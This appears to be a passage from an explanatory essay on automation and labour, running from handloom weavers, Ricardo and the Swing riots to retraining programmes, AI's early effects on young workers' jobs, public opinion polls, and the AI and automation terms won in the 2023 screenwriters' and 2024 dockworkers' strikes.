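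He concludes that without the good years the power loom might never have appeared. His figures better support a delay, since somebody would probably have built a faster loom eventually. Irish linen suggests how long the delay might have been. Power looms needed small changes to weave linen, but Ulster manufacturers kept using hand weavers through the 1840s because labour was so cheap. They turned to machines in the 1850s, after the Famine had killed or driven abroad so many people that wages rose.

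### What a week's weaving would buy

Consumer prices rose by about 10 per cent between the early 1800s and the early to middle 1820s. If that rise applies to the weaver who earned 240 pence a week in 1806, he would have needed 264 pence in 1820 to buy the same things. He earned 99 pence, so his week's work would have bought a little over a third of what it had in 1806.

A parliamentary committee of 1835 measured weavers' wages by the food they could buy. Between 1797 and 1804 a weaver's weekly wage of nearly 27 shillings could buy 100 pounds of flour, 142 of oatmeal, 826 of potatoes or 55 of meat. The committee averaged the four and got 281 pounds. For 1818 to 1825 the same average was 103 pounds, or 37 per cent of the earlier figure. This result is almost the same as the one from the price index, although averaging potatoes with meat is an odd way to measure a diet.

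These figures may be slightly unreliable, because weavers were petitioning for help when the committee sat and had a motive to exaggerate their hardship. But weavers were also working longer by then, so the fall in weekly pay understates the fall in hourly pay. Accounts of the best years describe weavers earning 40 shillings for a four-day week, while by the 1830s people generally believed they worked 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week.

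### Engels' pause

Nearly everyone else eventually gained, which is how economists usually answer the weavers' case, but ordinary wage earners gained little for several decades. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) names this period after Friedrich Engels, who described the pattern in 1844 in his book on the English working class. According to Allen's *Capital accumulation, technological change, and the distribution of income*, output per worker rose by 37 per cent between 1800 and 1840, while real wages stagnated and the rate of profit doubled.

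In Allen's explanation, the new techniques needed mills, engines and machines, which raised the return on capital. Savings came out of property income, so high profits financed the next round of mills. Investment caught up with what the new techniques required only after the middle of the century, and from then on wages rose in line with output.

Acemoglu and Johnson put more weight on what the machines did. How much an employer will pay depends on what one more worker would add to output, which can fall while output per worker rises. Suppose ten hand weavers make 100 yards a day, and an eleventh would add ten more. The owner then installs power looms that two people can mind, and they make 200 yards a day. Output per worker rises from 10 yards to 100, but a third person with no loom to mind would add almost nothing. Wages can still rise if the owner opens more mills or if the technology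 creates new kinds of work, as the railways did from the 1830s. Acemoglu and Johnson add that workers needed the power to claim a share of the gains, and before 1832 fewer than one British man in ten could vote.

Historians dispute how long the pause lasted and whether employers gained from it at workers' expense. Estimates of money wages agree closely, so the dispute over its length is mostly about prices. For 1815 to 1851, Gregory Clark finds that real wages rose by 51 per cent, while Charles Feinstein finds 21 per cent and Allen 25. Much of the gap comes from how they treat bread. Clark's first index gave bread and flour 18.5 per cent of a working family's spending, based partly on a political pamphlet from 1734, whereas Feinstein gave them about 30 per cent. Clark later raised the share but still estimated the price of bread from the price of wheat, while Allen used the recorded price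 of a loaf whose quality the law defined. Acemoglu and Johnson side with Allen, and his evidence on bread does seem better, because people bought loaves rather than wheat.

Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, makes a different objection. He accepts that output per worker grew faster than what wages would buy, but finds that labour's share of national income changed little. Both can be true because the things families bought did not become cheaper as fast as the things they made. Wages kept up with output when measured against the price of what workers produced, but lagged when measured against the price of what they consumed. If Crafts is right, employers as a class were not keeping the gains from the machines, and power explains less of the slow wage growth than Acemoglu and Johnson suggest.

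Handloom weavers' real pay fell steeply on both Clark's prices and Allen's. Even the gains that optimists find came mostly after 1815 and went to people in other trades.

### Ricardo changes his mind

David Ricardo, the most influential economist in Britain, at first believed that machinery helped all classes. In 1817 he rejected the writer John Barton's argument that machines could reduce the demand for labour, and in 1819 he told Parliament that machines "did not lessen the demand for labor". He reversed his position in 1821, in a chapter called "On Machinery" that he added to the third edition of his *Principles of Political Economy*. He now thought that replacing human labour with machinery was "often very injurious to the interests of the class of laborers" (quoted in Caprettini and Voth 2018, *Rage against the machines*).

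The chapter's argument is based on a worked example. A capitalist has £20,000, with £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 to spend on wages. In a year his workers make goods worth £15,000, which covers their wages and leaves him £2,000 profit. The next year he sets half of them to build a machine while the other half go on making goods, and he ends the year with a machine worth £7,500 and goods worth £7,500. He takes his usual £2,000 out of the goods, which leaves £5,500 for wages instead of £13,000. He is no poorer, because the machine will go on earning him his profit, but the workers he used to employ with the other £7,500 have no work.

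Working people thought that machinery often harmed them, and Ricardo wrote that this opinion agreed with the correct principles of political economy and did not come from prejudice or error. He went further in a letter of the same year, writing that if machines could do all the work that workers did, "there would be no demand for labor." Korinek makes much the same point in his warning about artificial general intelligence.

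In the chapter, Ricardo gave up the claim that no class could lose from machinery, but he did not argue for breaking machines. He said he had imagined a sudden invention to make the principle clear, and that real machines arrive gradually and are mostly paid for with new savings instead of money that was paying wages. He also thought that discouraging machinery would only drive a country's capital abroad. Joel Mokyr and two colleagues read him as still expecting higher productivity to raise saving, and with it the demand for labour, in the long run.

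Acemoglu and Johnson use Ricardo's change of mind as a lesson for the present, and they think the weavers probably caused it. Ricardo had entered Parliament in 1819 and sat on a committee on poor relief. In August of that year, troops broke up a huge meeting for political reform in Manchester, where weavers were very angry. The explanation is plausible, but nobody has found the moment when he changed his mind, and historians have noticed that the reasoning in his chapter on machinery is much like Barton's earlier reasoning. A research summary from MIT's Stone Center (2026) omits Acemoglu and Johnson's caution and has Ricardo changing his mind after "witnessing firsthand" the collapse of weavers' wages.

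Their argument about AI does not depend on his motives. They take from Ricardo the point that higher output does not guarantee that workers benefit if the technology only replaces them. They draw on E. P. Thompson for the factory's effect on power, because a weaver who had chosen his own hours became a "hand" under supervision. They conclude that AI could help workers if firms use it to create new tasks and give people better information, but that it could do as much harm as the early mills, or more, if firms use it mainly to replace and watch them.

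### Does resistance always fail?

Even people who sympathise with the weavers often think that fighting the machines was useless. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* draws on examples from Venetian scribes to the Luddites and predicts that economic protest against AI will be "noisy, full of drama and ultimately fruitless", because most people gain from cheaper goods and so ignore the few who lose. The writer grants that today's threatened professionals are more numerous than the croppers were and have far more influence over politics and the press. He also remarks that many of the graduates now protesting barely cared about self-checkout machines.

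The test in that article, whether any group has entirely blocked a new technology in the long run, is very demanding. A labourer of 40 who keeps a machine out of his parish for twenty years has failed by that standard, though he has kept his work for most of his remaining life. Hobsbawm traced the assumption that resistance was futile to nineteenth-century defenders of the new economy, who thought workers had to be taught to accept economic truths.

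The Swing riots of 1830 to 1832 are the best case for testing it. Farm labourers could earn half their winter income by threshing, which meant beating grain loose from the husk with a hand flail. A horse-driven threshing machine let each worker thresh five times as much, and a water-driven one ten times as much. From August 1830 labourers burned farm buildings, sent letters signed by an imaginary Captain Swing, and attacked 514 threshing machines before the end of the year. The riots included more than 3,000 incidents in 45 counties. The army put them down, and judges passed 252 death sentences, most of which the Crown commuted.

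Historians had also blamed the unrest on bad harvests, Irish migrants, poor relief and news of revolution in France. To isolate the effect of the machines, Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, searched 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to 1830 for farm sales and other advertisements that mentioned a threshing machine, and added machines listed in official farming surveys. They matched these to records of unrest in 9,674 parishes. Riots occurred in 13.6 per cent of parishes where they found no machine and 26.1 per cent of parishes where they found one.

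That comparison could mislead, since a farmer who expected trouble might not buy a machine. The two economists therefore looked for something that affected machine purchases but had no other effect on unrest, and chose soil. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers tended not to sow wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with only heavy soil had about half as many machines as parishes with none, and fewer riots, although the two kinds of parish had been about equally peaceful before 1830. This is good evidence that the machines themselves caused unrest.

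The size of the effect is less certain. The soil method implies that one extra machine led to about six and a half extra riots, in a country where the average parish had 0.3. The estimate is probably this high mostly because the newspapers missed nearly all the machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and only 36 of those had ever advertised one, so each machine in the count may represent several. The link between machines and riots was also about three times as strong in parishes far from manufacturing towns as in those nearer to them, where labourers could walk to another job and had less reason to riot.

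The riots seem to have slowed the spread of farm machinery. Caprettini and Voth wrote in a 2018 brief that farmers in riot areas afterwards avoided several kinds of new machines, and that patenting was lower near the unrest, although it had not been lower there before 1830. In the abstract of their working paper, they wrote that the slowdown lasted for decades. The 2020 journal version omits this result, perhaps for lack of space, but the omission is a reason to trust it less than the findings that were kept. In their 1969 history of the riots, Hobsbawm and George Rudé had reached a similar view from quite different evidence. They judged that threshing machines did not return on the old scale, and that these unorganised labourers were the most successful machine breakers of the century.

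The labourers resisted machines more successfully than the weavers did, partly because threshing machines were worth less to their owners than power looms. A threshing machine saved a farmer some winter wages, but many farmers could manage without one, and a burnt rick cost more than the machine saved. A Manchester mill owner was making a fortune from his power looms, and thick walls protected them.

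### The engineers' lockout of 1852

The men who built machines had far more bargaining power than the handloom weavers who competed with those machines. The builders were skilled metalworkers, then called engineers, who had served apprenticeships and shaped iron with hammer, chisel and file. By the 1840s their employers were installing planing, slotting and boring machines that cut metal to a set pattern with so little guidance that a labourer or a boy could mind one. The builders of looms and spinning machines now faced the deskilling that their own products had brought to textiles, which is why people compare today's programmers to them.

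In 1851 several craft societies joined to form the Amalgamated Society of Engineers, with more than 11,000 members. At Hibbert and Platt in Oldham, a leading maker of textile machinery, the men wanted labourers taken off the new machines. Nationally, the union demanded an end to piecework and regular overtime from January 1852. The employers believed the real issue was who should run the machines, and insisted that the decision was theirs alone.

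On 10 January the large firms of Lancashire and London locked their workers out. A group of Christian Socialists, among them lawyers and clergymen, took the engineers' side in print and in lectures. The union ran short of money, and by April the men were returning to work on the employers' terms, which included a signed declaration that they would leave the union. Many signed but kept up their membership. James Nasmyth, the inventor of the steam hammer, later told a royal commission that automatic tools had let him cut the number of grown men in his works from 1,500 to 750.

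The engineers lost the dispute over machines but avoided the weavers' decline. Within a few years their union was larger than before the lockout. Demand for engines, ships and machine tools kept growing, and employers still needed workers to set up the new tools, fit parts together and make repairs. Apprenticed engineers remained among the better-paid manual workers in Britain for the rest of the century, though men without their training now did part of the work.

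## Advice to displaced workers, from "learn to code" to "learn a trade"

Factories in the United States employed about 17 million people in 2000 and fewer than 12 million in 2010. Politicians and business leaders mostly told those who lost their jobs to train for something else, and from about 2012 they often suggested computer programming. Since 2022 commentators have been telling office workers, including programmers, to learn a trade such as plumbing.

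### What robots did to jobs and wages

Machines caused only part of the job losses in American factories. The best-known attempt to measure that part is *Robots and Jobs* (2020), by economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. They studied industrial robots, the programmable arms that weld, paint and move parts without an operator, in 722 American commuting zones (areas within which people travel to work) from 1990 to 2007.

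Nobody had counted the robots in each place, so Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated the number from each place's mix of industries. Suppose car makers across the country add 20 robots per thousand workers and other industries add none. A town with half its workers in car plants would score 10 robots per thousand workers, and a town with a twentieth of its workers there would score 1. If robots reduce employment, it should fall further in the first town. But American car makers might have bought robots because they were already in trouble, and that trouble could have caused the job losses. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore predicted each industry's robot use from its use in European countries that had adopted robots earlier.

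Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that one more robot per thousand workers cut the share of local people in work by about 0.4 of a percentage point and local wages by about 0.8 per cent. Robots also make goods such as cars cheaper for buyers in other towns, so the national effect was smaller, at about 0.2 of a point and 0.4 per cent. The United States added roughly one robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007, which implies a total loss of about 400,000 jobs. These estimates would be misleading if something else had hurt the same industries in both Europe and America. The two economists did allow for Chinese imports, which probably eliminated more American jobs than robots did.

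Wolfgang Dauth and three colleagues used a similar method for Germany, which had far more robots per worker, and found no fall in total employment. Service firms added about as many jobs as factories lost. German manufacturers generally kept their existing workers and hired fewer young people, similar to how Victorian shoemaking shrank.

### What retraining delivered

The main American programme for laid-off factory workers, Trade Adjustment Assistance, dates from 1962. It paid for training and longer unemployment benefits for people who lost their jobs to foreign competition. Workers replaced by robots did not qualify and had to rely on general training schemes.

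The research firm Mathematica evaluated the trade programme in 2012 by comparing participants with similar laid-off workers who had claimed ordinary unemployment benefit. After four years, participants were still earning about $3,300 a year less than the comparison group. Some of the gap arose because the comparison group had gone straight back to work while participants were in class. The two groups may also have differed in ways that Mathematica couldn't see, since people with good prospects have less reason to enrol.

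The economist Benjamin Hyman avoided that problem. Government investigators decided which groups of workers qualified, and some were more lenient than others. Cases were assigned almost at random, so he could compare workers who got help with similar workers who drew a strict investigator. Those who got help earned about $50,000 more over ten years, but by the end of that period they no longer earned more per year than the others. His design is the more convincing of the two, although it measures the combined effect of benefits and training, not the effect of training alone.

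Evidence on ordinary training courses is less encouraging. In a large experiment for the US Department of Labor, officials gave randomly chosen jobseekers access to training funded under the Workforce Investment Act of 1998, but this did not raise their earnings in the first thirty months. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan found better results for displaced workers in Washington State, where a year at a community college raised long-run earnings by about 9 per cent for men and 13 per cent for women, with larger gains from technical courses. They had earlier found that long-serving workers displaced in Pennsylvania lost about 25 per cent of their earnings. If both results applied to a man who used to earn $40,000, his earnings would drop to $30,000 and then rise to $32,700 after a year of study, still $7,300 less than before.

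### "Learn to code"

In January 2012 Michael Bloomberg, then mayor of New York, said his New Year's resolution was to learn to code. In 2013 the charity Code.org began campaigning for programming in schools with a video featuring Bill Gates and Mark Zuckerberg, and that December President Obama asked young Americans to try an hour of it. The advice was at first mostly for schoolchildren, but it soon spread to adults out of work. In 2015 Obama started a programme called TechHire to train people quickly for computing jobs, and two businessmen in Pikeville, Kentucky, opened a software firm, Bit Source, to employ former coal workers. More than 900 people applied for about ten places.

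Bloomberg himself told an energy conference in April 2014, "You're not going to teach a coal miner to code." Bit Source did teach some miners, but the harder problem was that there were too few computing jobs to employ a coalfield's workforce. There were also problems with the teaching, and former students in West Virginia sued a training charity, Mined Minds, saying it had promised them jobs that never came. Even so, Joe Biden told a New Hampshire audience in December 2019 that "anybody who can throw coal into a furnace can learn how to program".

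By January 2019, "learn to code" had become a taunt. That month BuzzFeed, the newspaper chain Gannett and Verizon, which owned HuffPost, announced job cuts within days of one another. Journalists who wrote on Twitter that they had lost their jobs received many replies telling them to learn to code. Some replies included threats, and users of the message board 4chan had encouraged the campaign. Twitter told reporters it would act on the phrase where people used it for targeted harassment, and many people took this to be a ban.

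The "learn to code" taunt depended on the belief that journalists had cheerfully given miners the same advice. Some news outlets had run hopeful features about coding classes in coal country. But a young reporter laid off from BuzzFeed had probably written none of them, and the politicians and executives who had given the advice were not losing their jobs.

### Why the advice turned round

The advice to "learn to code" fitted the theory of automation that most economists held at the time. In 2003 David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued that a computer could do a task only if a programmer could write down the rules for it. By that reasoning, routine work was vulnerable, whether on an assembly line or in a payroll office. Work that needed judgement looked safe, as did manual work in unpredictable places, such as cleaning a house. Programming, design and research looked like the best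 choices because computers made people in those jobs more productive.

*Generative Artificial Intelligence Shatters Models of AI and Labor* (Frank, 2023), a brief for a Canadian parliamentary committee, quotes a famous 2013 forecast by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford. They wrote that machines were unlikely to take over jobs needing a high degree of creative intelligence "in the next decades". They were wrong about creative work, as programs were writing essays and making pictures within ten years. But they did expect automation to threaten desk jobs as well as manual ones, and their list of jobs at risk included many desk jobs, such as telemarketing.

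Generative AI escaped the old limit because it learns from examples instead of rules that someone has written down, and the internet supplied enormous numbers of written pages, pictures and computer programs. There is no comparable record of what a plumber's hands do under a sink, and a machine that could use one would also need a body that fits in the space. Economists now rank jobs by exposure, which estimates how many of an occupation's tasks AI can do or speed up, not how many jobs are lost. *AI and Labor Market Trends* (Chandar, 2026) lists mathematicians, court reporters and proofreaders among the most exposed occupations.

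In June 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make current AI systems possible, advised people worried about their careers to train as plumbers. By the next summer such advice was widespread. *Job Forever* (2026), an Agence France-Presse story in the Deccan Chronicle, called trade schools "all the rage in the AI era" in its headline. Lloyd Alter's *Should we tell our kids to become bricklayers?* (2026) quotes an Atlantic article by Annie Lowrey that reported soaring demand for pipe fitters and crane operators in their twenties and collapsing demand for young legal associates. Alter answers that bricklaying is a terrible job, with far more over-exertion injuries than building work in general.

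Jesse Smith became an apprentice in the building trades more than thirty years ago. At 20 he broke both heels in a construction accident, and doctors were unsure whether he would recover. In *So You Think You Could Be An Electrician?*, Smith (2026) points out that most people who recommend the trades have degrees themselves, whereas the older men on his sites used to badger apprentices to go back to school. He argues that graduates still earn more because of their degrees, that pay in the trades is not rising quickly, and that the typical blue-collar worker is more like an Amazon delivery driver on about $40,000 a year than an electrician. His evidence on pay is about the past, though, while the people recommending plumbing are forecasting what a degree will be worth later.

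The size of the trades is also a problem for the forecast. *Plumbing or college* (Nordqvist 2026) reports official projections that employment of American plumbers and pipefitters will grow by 7 per cent between 2025 and 2035, against 3 per cent for all occupations. It gives their median wage as $63,800. About half a million people do this work, so 7 per cent means about 35,000 extra jobs in ten years. Retirements will open many more places, but software developers alone outnumber plumbers by about three to one. If a large share of them became plumbers, they would drive down plumbers' pay, as displaced spinners drove down weavers' pay when they crowded into handloom weaving.

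So far there is no sign of a rush into hands-on jobs. *Fearing AI, young workers retrain for hands-on jobs* (Yoder, 2026) describes a marketing student who became a primary school teacher partly because he had watched ChatGPT do the tasks of his summer internship. The number of Americans aged 24 and under in registered apprenticeships rose by 20 per cent between 2022 and 2024, and enrolment in Teach for America, which places graduates in poor schools, rose by 43 per cent from 2022 to 2025. But Yoder notes that researchers know very little about how many people are switching because of AI. In *We Can't Weld Our Way Out of an AI Employment Crisis*, a financial adviser's column, Schwab Wangers (2026) complains that people who tell office workers to learn a trade offer no help with the money or the distress involved, a complaint that steelworkers could also have made about coding courses.

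### Young workers in exposed jobs

The strongest evidence that office workers are already losing jobs to AI comes from payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used monthly data from ADP, a payroll company. They followed a fixed set of firms, which together had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time staff, from January 2021 to June 2026, and sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI.

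Across all ages, there was no widespread loss of jobs in the firms studied. Employment rose by about 6 per cent between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 per cent. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. For every 100 young workers in exposed jobs at the start, there were 89 at the end. Had their employment kept pace with the others, there would have been 110. That is a shortfall of 19 per cent, up from 15 per cent a year earlier. Older workers in exposed jobs showed no comparable gap.

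Firms opened the gap by hiring fewer young people. Young workers in exposed jobs did not leave or lose them any faster than others, and basic pay hardly moved. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, and held steady or rose where they mostly use it to help them work. Erik Brynjolfsson and his colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge that can be written down and taught, which is most of what a new graduate has, and is less good at what people learn through years of practice.

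Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe these patterns without claiming to have shown that AI caused them. The most serious difficulty in attributing them to AI is education. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, but by only 9 points when the researchers compared occupations with similar shares of graduates. In their shorter run of data, the same adjustment shrank the gap from 19 points to 6, too small to distinguish from chance. A general slump in hiring graduates could explain much of the pattern. But if AI replaces what people learn at university, holding education constant removes part of the effect they are looking for. They also found a similar gap among jobs that do not need a degree, which a graduate slump would not produce.

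Another difficulty is that AI is a poor explanation for what happened in 2022. *What is really happening to jobs?*, an evidence review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, cites two studies in which hiring in exposed occupations began to fall after the Federal Reserve raised interest rates in March 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. The spread of remote work may also have discouraged employers from hiring beginners, who learn more slowly at a distance. AI is a much better explanation for 2025 and 2026, because the payroll gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked. The gap also barely changes when Brynjolfsson and his colleagues allow for how sensitive each occupation is to those rates.

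Unemployment figures are less alarming. According to SIEPR, unemployment has risen slightly less since 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI (0.77 percentage points) than in the least exposed (0.85). Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, studied the summer of 2026, the first in which they thought AI use at work was common enough to have a visible effect. They found no unusual jump in unemployment among new graduates, even after counting those who wanted a job but had stopped looking or had not yet begun to look.

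These results are compatible with the payroll study, which found that jobs for young people were growing in the least exposed occupations. A graduate who hoped to be a programmer and ends up as a nurse's aide has lost something, but the unemployment rate doesn't reflect it because she counts as employed.

European studies also point towards less hiring. In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) tracked Danish firms that began using AI in 2023. By late 2025, employment at these firms had fallen 11 per cent further behind its earlier trend than employment at firms that had not adopted AI. The whole effect came from firms with the equivalent of fewer than 100 full-time staff, which hired less but did not lay people off, and it was too small to show in national employment. In France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI* that permanent hires of young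 people had dropped more in exposed occupations, while total employment at firms using AI intensively was no different from elsewhere. By contrast with the Danish study, an American study in the SIEPR review found that employment at firms that bought AI grew by 10 per cent in two years, though this may be because expanding firms are more willing to buy new tools.

### The double-standard charge

Many people have noticed that the alarm about automation grew louder when the threatened jobs required degrees. Smith describes a crude version of this complaint, in which the nerds finally get their comeuppance and hard-working tradesmen inherit the country. A better version is not spiteful and does not accuse anyone of lying.

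For thirty years, educated people ran the institutions that decided how to treat displaced factory workers. They told welders that machines made the country richer, that the losers would find other work, and that the government had done its part once it had paid for a course. By 2012 they had good evidence that the courses often failed to restore people's pay, but they did not change the policy much. They also benefited from automation themselves, through cheaper cars. Now that machines write copy and draw pictures, members of the same class want consent, compensation and limits on what an employer may automate, though they would have called a welder a Luddite for asking for these things. Either the old argument was sound and also applies to copywriters, whose clients' customers gain from cheaper copy, or the welders were owed much more than a course.

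A 2017 survey by the Pew Research Center provides some evidence for this. Pew asked whether there should be limits on how many jobs businesses can replace with machines, even if the machines are better and cheaper. About seven in ten Americans with no more than a high school diploma wanted limits, compared with only about four in ten college graduates. Graduates, who supposedly cheered for robots, were therefore divided about them.

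The charge is also aimed at the wrong generation. Someone aged 23 in 2026 was about ten when Obama asked schoolchildren to try coding. She had no say in how anyone treated the welders, and many of her classmates followed the advice they were given and learned to code.

People who reject the charge say AI is different from robots, usually because it is faster, because it reaches more kinds of work, or because of what is lost when a machine does mental work.

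The speed of automation matters to policy. SIEPR notes that a change over three years could displace many workers at once, while one over twenty would give them time to adapt. More than 40 per cent of employed Americans already use AI at work, but the effects on employment have so far been gradual. Even if robots and imports came slowly overall, job losses could still be sudden in a town whose only car plant closed.

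The argument that AI could replace more kinds of work is stronger. The advice to "learn to code" depended on there being growing work that machines could not do. If AI takes over all office work and robots later take over the trades, displaced workers will have no other work to move to, which is the future Korinek warns about. This would justify doing far more for displaced workers now than governments did in 2005. It doesn't show that governments did enough then, because a 55-year-old miner in eastern Kentucky had no other work to move to either.

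Many welders, like the croppers before them, would dispute the common claim that automating mental work is a greater loss because writing, art or mathematics expresses a person in a way that welding does not. A more practical argument is that junior lawyers and programmers learn by doing simple tasks, so a firm that gives those tasks to AI may have no senior staff in fifteen years. That is a real loss, and it may be larger than the harm done by robots. But toolmaking also loses its skilled workers when factories stop taking apprentices, and few editorial writers worried about that.

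All these replies can support stronger protection for workers today, but they do little to excuse the earlier indifference. The charge of a double standard also has a limit, because an injustice that people notice only when it affects them is still an injustice. Copywriters who failed to speak up for welders have lost some standing to complain, but they still have a right to fair treatment.

### Have people changed their minds?

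Most Americans were already worried about automation before generative AI. In the same 2017 Pew survey, 72 per cent said they were worried about a future in which robots and computers could do many human jobs, and 85 per cent said they would support restricting machines to dangerous or unhealthy work. Pew's later questions are about AI and are worded differently, so we can't compare the figures to measure how much opinion has changed.

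Pew's longest-running question about AI, first asked in 2021, is whether its growing use in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In 2021, 37 per cent were more concerned than excited. By 2023 the figure was 52 per cent, and it has hardly changed since. It was 50 per cent in June 2025 and 52 per cent in June 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026). Nearly all the increase came in the first year or so after ChatGPT's release.

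According to Pew Research Center's *More Americans think AI will take people's jobs than 2 years ago*, the share who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next twenty years rose from 64 per cent in 2024 to 71 per cent in 2026. Among adults under 30, Yoder reports, it rose from 61 to 73 per cent, so young adults went from slightly more hopeful than average to slightly less hopeful. This is consistent with their reacting to the job market that the payroll study describes, but they may equally be reacting to news stories about it.

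Gallup has asked workers since 2017 whether they worry that technology will make their job obsolete, and this is the best available question that was asked in the same words before 2020. Between 2021 and 2023 the share of graduates who worried rose from 8 to 20 per cent, while the share among other workers barely changed. Manual workers had been worried for years, and graduates became worried when the threat reached their jobs. This is as close as the polls come to showing the shift that the double-standard charge describes.

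The latest large poll suggests broad support for government action. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC Center survey of 2,140 American adults in late September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. In the survey, 64 per cent said AI was developing too quickly and only 8 per cent said too slowly. Democrats were more likely to say too quickly (76 per cent, against 54 per cent of Republicans), but the parties agreed about protecting workers, which about eight in ten adults said should be an extremely or very important priority for the government. People rarely tell a pollster that protecting workers is unimportant, so the figure on speed is probably more informative.

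Americans also seem unconvinced that economic growth will bring jobs. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes an October 2026 survey of more than 7,300 adults. People who thought AI would speed up economic growth outnumbered those who did not by 10 points, so an economist who says AI will raise total output is telling many of them something they already believe. On whether AI would create more jobs, the doubters led by about 30 points.

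These questions apply to a copywriter's job as much as to a welder's. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his chief worry about AI was the loss of jobs, including his own, as Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports. He imagined driverless trucks running on the interstate day and night.

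## Two strikes over automation: screenwriters in 2023 and dockworkers in 2024

Two American unions sought protection against automation from their employers rather than from politicians. The Writers Guild of America (WGA), whose members write films and television, began a 148-day strike on 2 May 2023. The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), the dockworkers' union on the East and Gulf coasts, struck for three days in October 2024.

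Hobsbawm called the Luddites' raids "collective bargaining by riot". The American screenwriters' and dockworkers' unions could bargain without rioting because federal law protects the right to strike over pay and conditions. Their strikes seem to offer a test of whether people judge mental and manual workers differently.

### The writers' terms

When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the Guild was about to negotiate a new contract with the Hollywood studios. Studios were already giving more work to fewer writers, according to Henerson (2026) in the Guild's magazine, and AI looked like a way to go further.

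Most of the dispute was about money and staffing. The WGA (2023) listed the two sides' demands and offers on 1 May, the day before the strike, and valued its own proposals at about $429 million a year and the studios' offer at $86 million. It also demanded that, on any project under the contract, "AI can't write or rewrite literary material", AI output could not serve as source material, and nobody could use members' scripts to train AI. The studios rejected the AI demands and offered an annual meeting to discuss technology.

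Three days later, the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the studios, explained their position in a press release, *Read the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producer Positions* (2023). The AMPTP said that writers wanted to use AI themselves without changing how credits were decided, which was complicated because nobody can copyright AI material, and that the existing contract already allowed only a person to be a writer.

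The September 2023 agreement was a compromise between the two positions. Its new Article 72 starts from the principle that AI is not a person and so cannot be a writer (WGA, 2023). Anything AI produces therefore "shall not be considered literary material", the contract's term for writing that earns a fee and a credit.

Suppose the minimum fee is $100,000 for a new screenplay and $30,000 for rewriting an existing one (both figures are invented). Without Article 72, a studio could have a program produce a screenplay, hire a writer to fix it for $30,000 and save $70,000. Under Article 72, the writer who fixes the program's draft counts as the first writer, so the studio owes her at least $100,000. If it later hires a second writer to revise her version, it owes that writer at least $30,000. The studio also may not publish the AI draft first to get around the rule.

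Article 72 therefore lets studios use AI, but they can't save money by using it to turn a well-paid job into a low-paid one. The Midlands knitters had wanted much the same when they fought over the price of a stocking and who was allowed to make it. A studio must also tell a writer when it gives her AI material. It cannot require her to write with a program such as ChatGPT, though she may choose to if the studio agrees. One writer told LAist that every writer he knew loathed AI, but that the terms left room for future uses such as research.

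The Guild had asked for a ban on training AI with members' scripts but did not get one. The two sides agreed only to reserve their legal rights. VICE reported in its headline that studios could still use AI. Article 72 also does not stop a studio from hiring three writers where it once hired six and expecting the same number of scripts.

The Guild tried to prevent that by proposing staffing rules, such as at least eight writers on a ten-episode series. The studios called this "a hiring quota" that would make them employ people they did not need. The final contract set lower minimums.

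The writers renewed their contract in April 2026 without a strike. By then they were more worried about their health fund than about AI, because there were fewer jobs in the industry and medical costs had risen sharply. The new text from the WGA (2026) keeps Article 72 and adds a requirement that studios notify the Guild in writing if they license scripts to train a commercial AI system. If the Guild asks, the studio must also meet to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers.

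The new duty applies only when the studio is paid, the buyer is an unaffiliated company and the system is open to the public, so a studio that trained a private model on its own scripts would not have to tell anyone. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* described the deal as light on AI and said licensing scripts for training would be only slightly more onerous for studios.

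The Guild has continued to fight the use of writers' work to train AI outside the contract. According to the WGA's *Know Your Rights* page, updated in November 2026, the Guild wrote to the heads of seven studios in December 2024, urging them to stop AI companies from taking writers' work. In October 2026 it joined two court briefs supporting the New York Times in its case against Microsoft and OpenAI. It also tells members to refuse when a studio asks to transcribe a pitch meeting with AI, because a transcript amounts to free written work.

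### The dockworkers' terms

The dockworkers settled pay before automation. They went back to work after three days, when the employers agreed to raise wages by 62 per cent over six years. Fortune (2025) reported that the top hourly wage would go from $39 to $63 if the two sides agreed on automation by 15 January.

The Maritime Executive reported that the union had said it would accept no automation or semi-automation anywhere in a port. Semi-automation is already common. At a terminal in Bayonne, New Jersey, the cranes that stack containers make part of each movement without an operator. A worker watching a video feed lifts and places the container, so one person can run several cranes, each of which would once have needed its own operator.

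The final contract, published by the employers' group USMX, bans the development of fully automated terminals and the use of fully automated container-handling equipment during its term. This ban covers only terminals and equipment "devoid of human interaction". Employers also may not use remotely operated cranes to load and unload ships.

Employers can bring in other technology after following a set procedure. The employer writes to the union, and the two sides have 120 days to agree locally on how many people the new equipment needs. If they fail, a committee with equal numbers from each side has 30 days to settle the dispute before it goes to an arbitrator, whose decision is final. A dispute can take six months to reach the arbitrator, so the union can delay new equipment and bargain over its terms, but cannot veto it.

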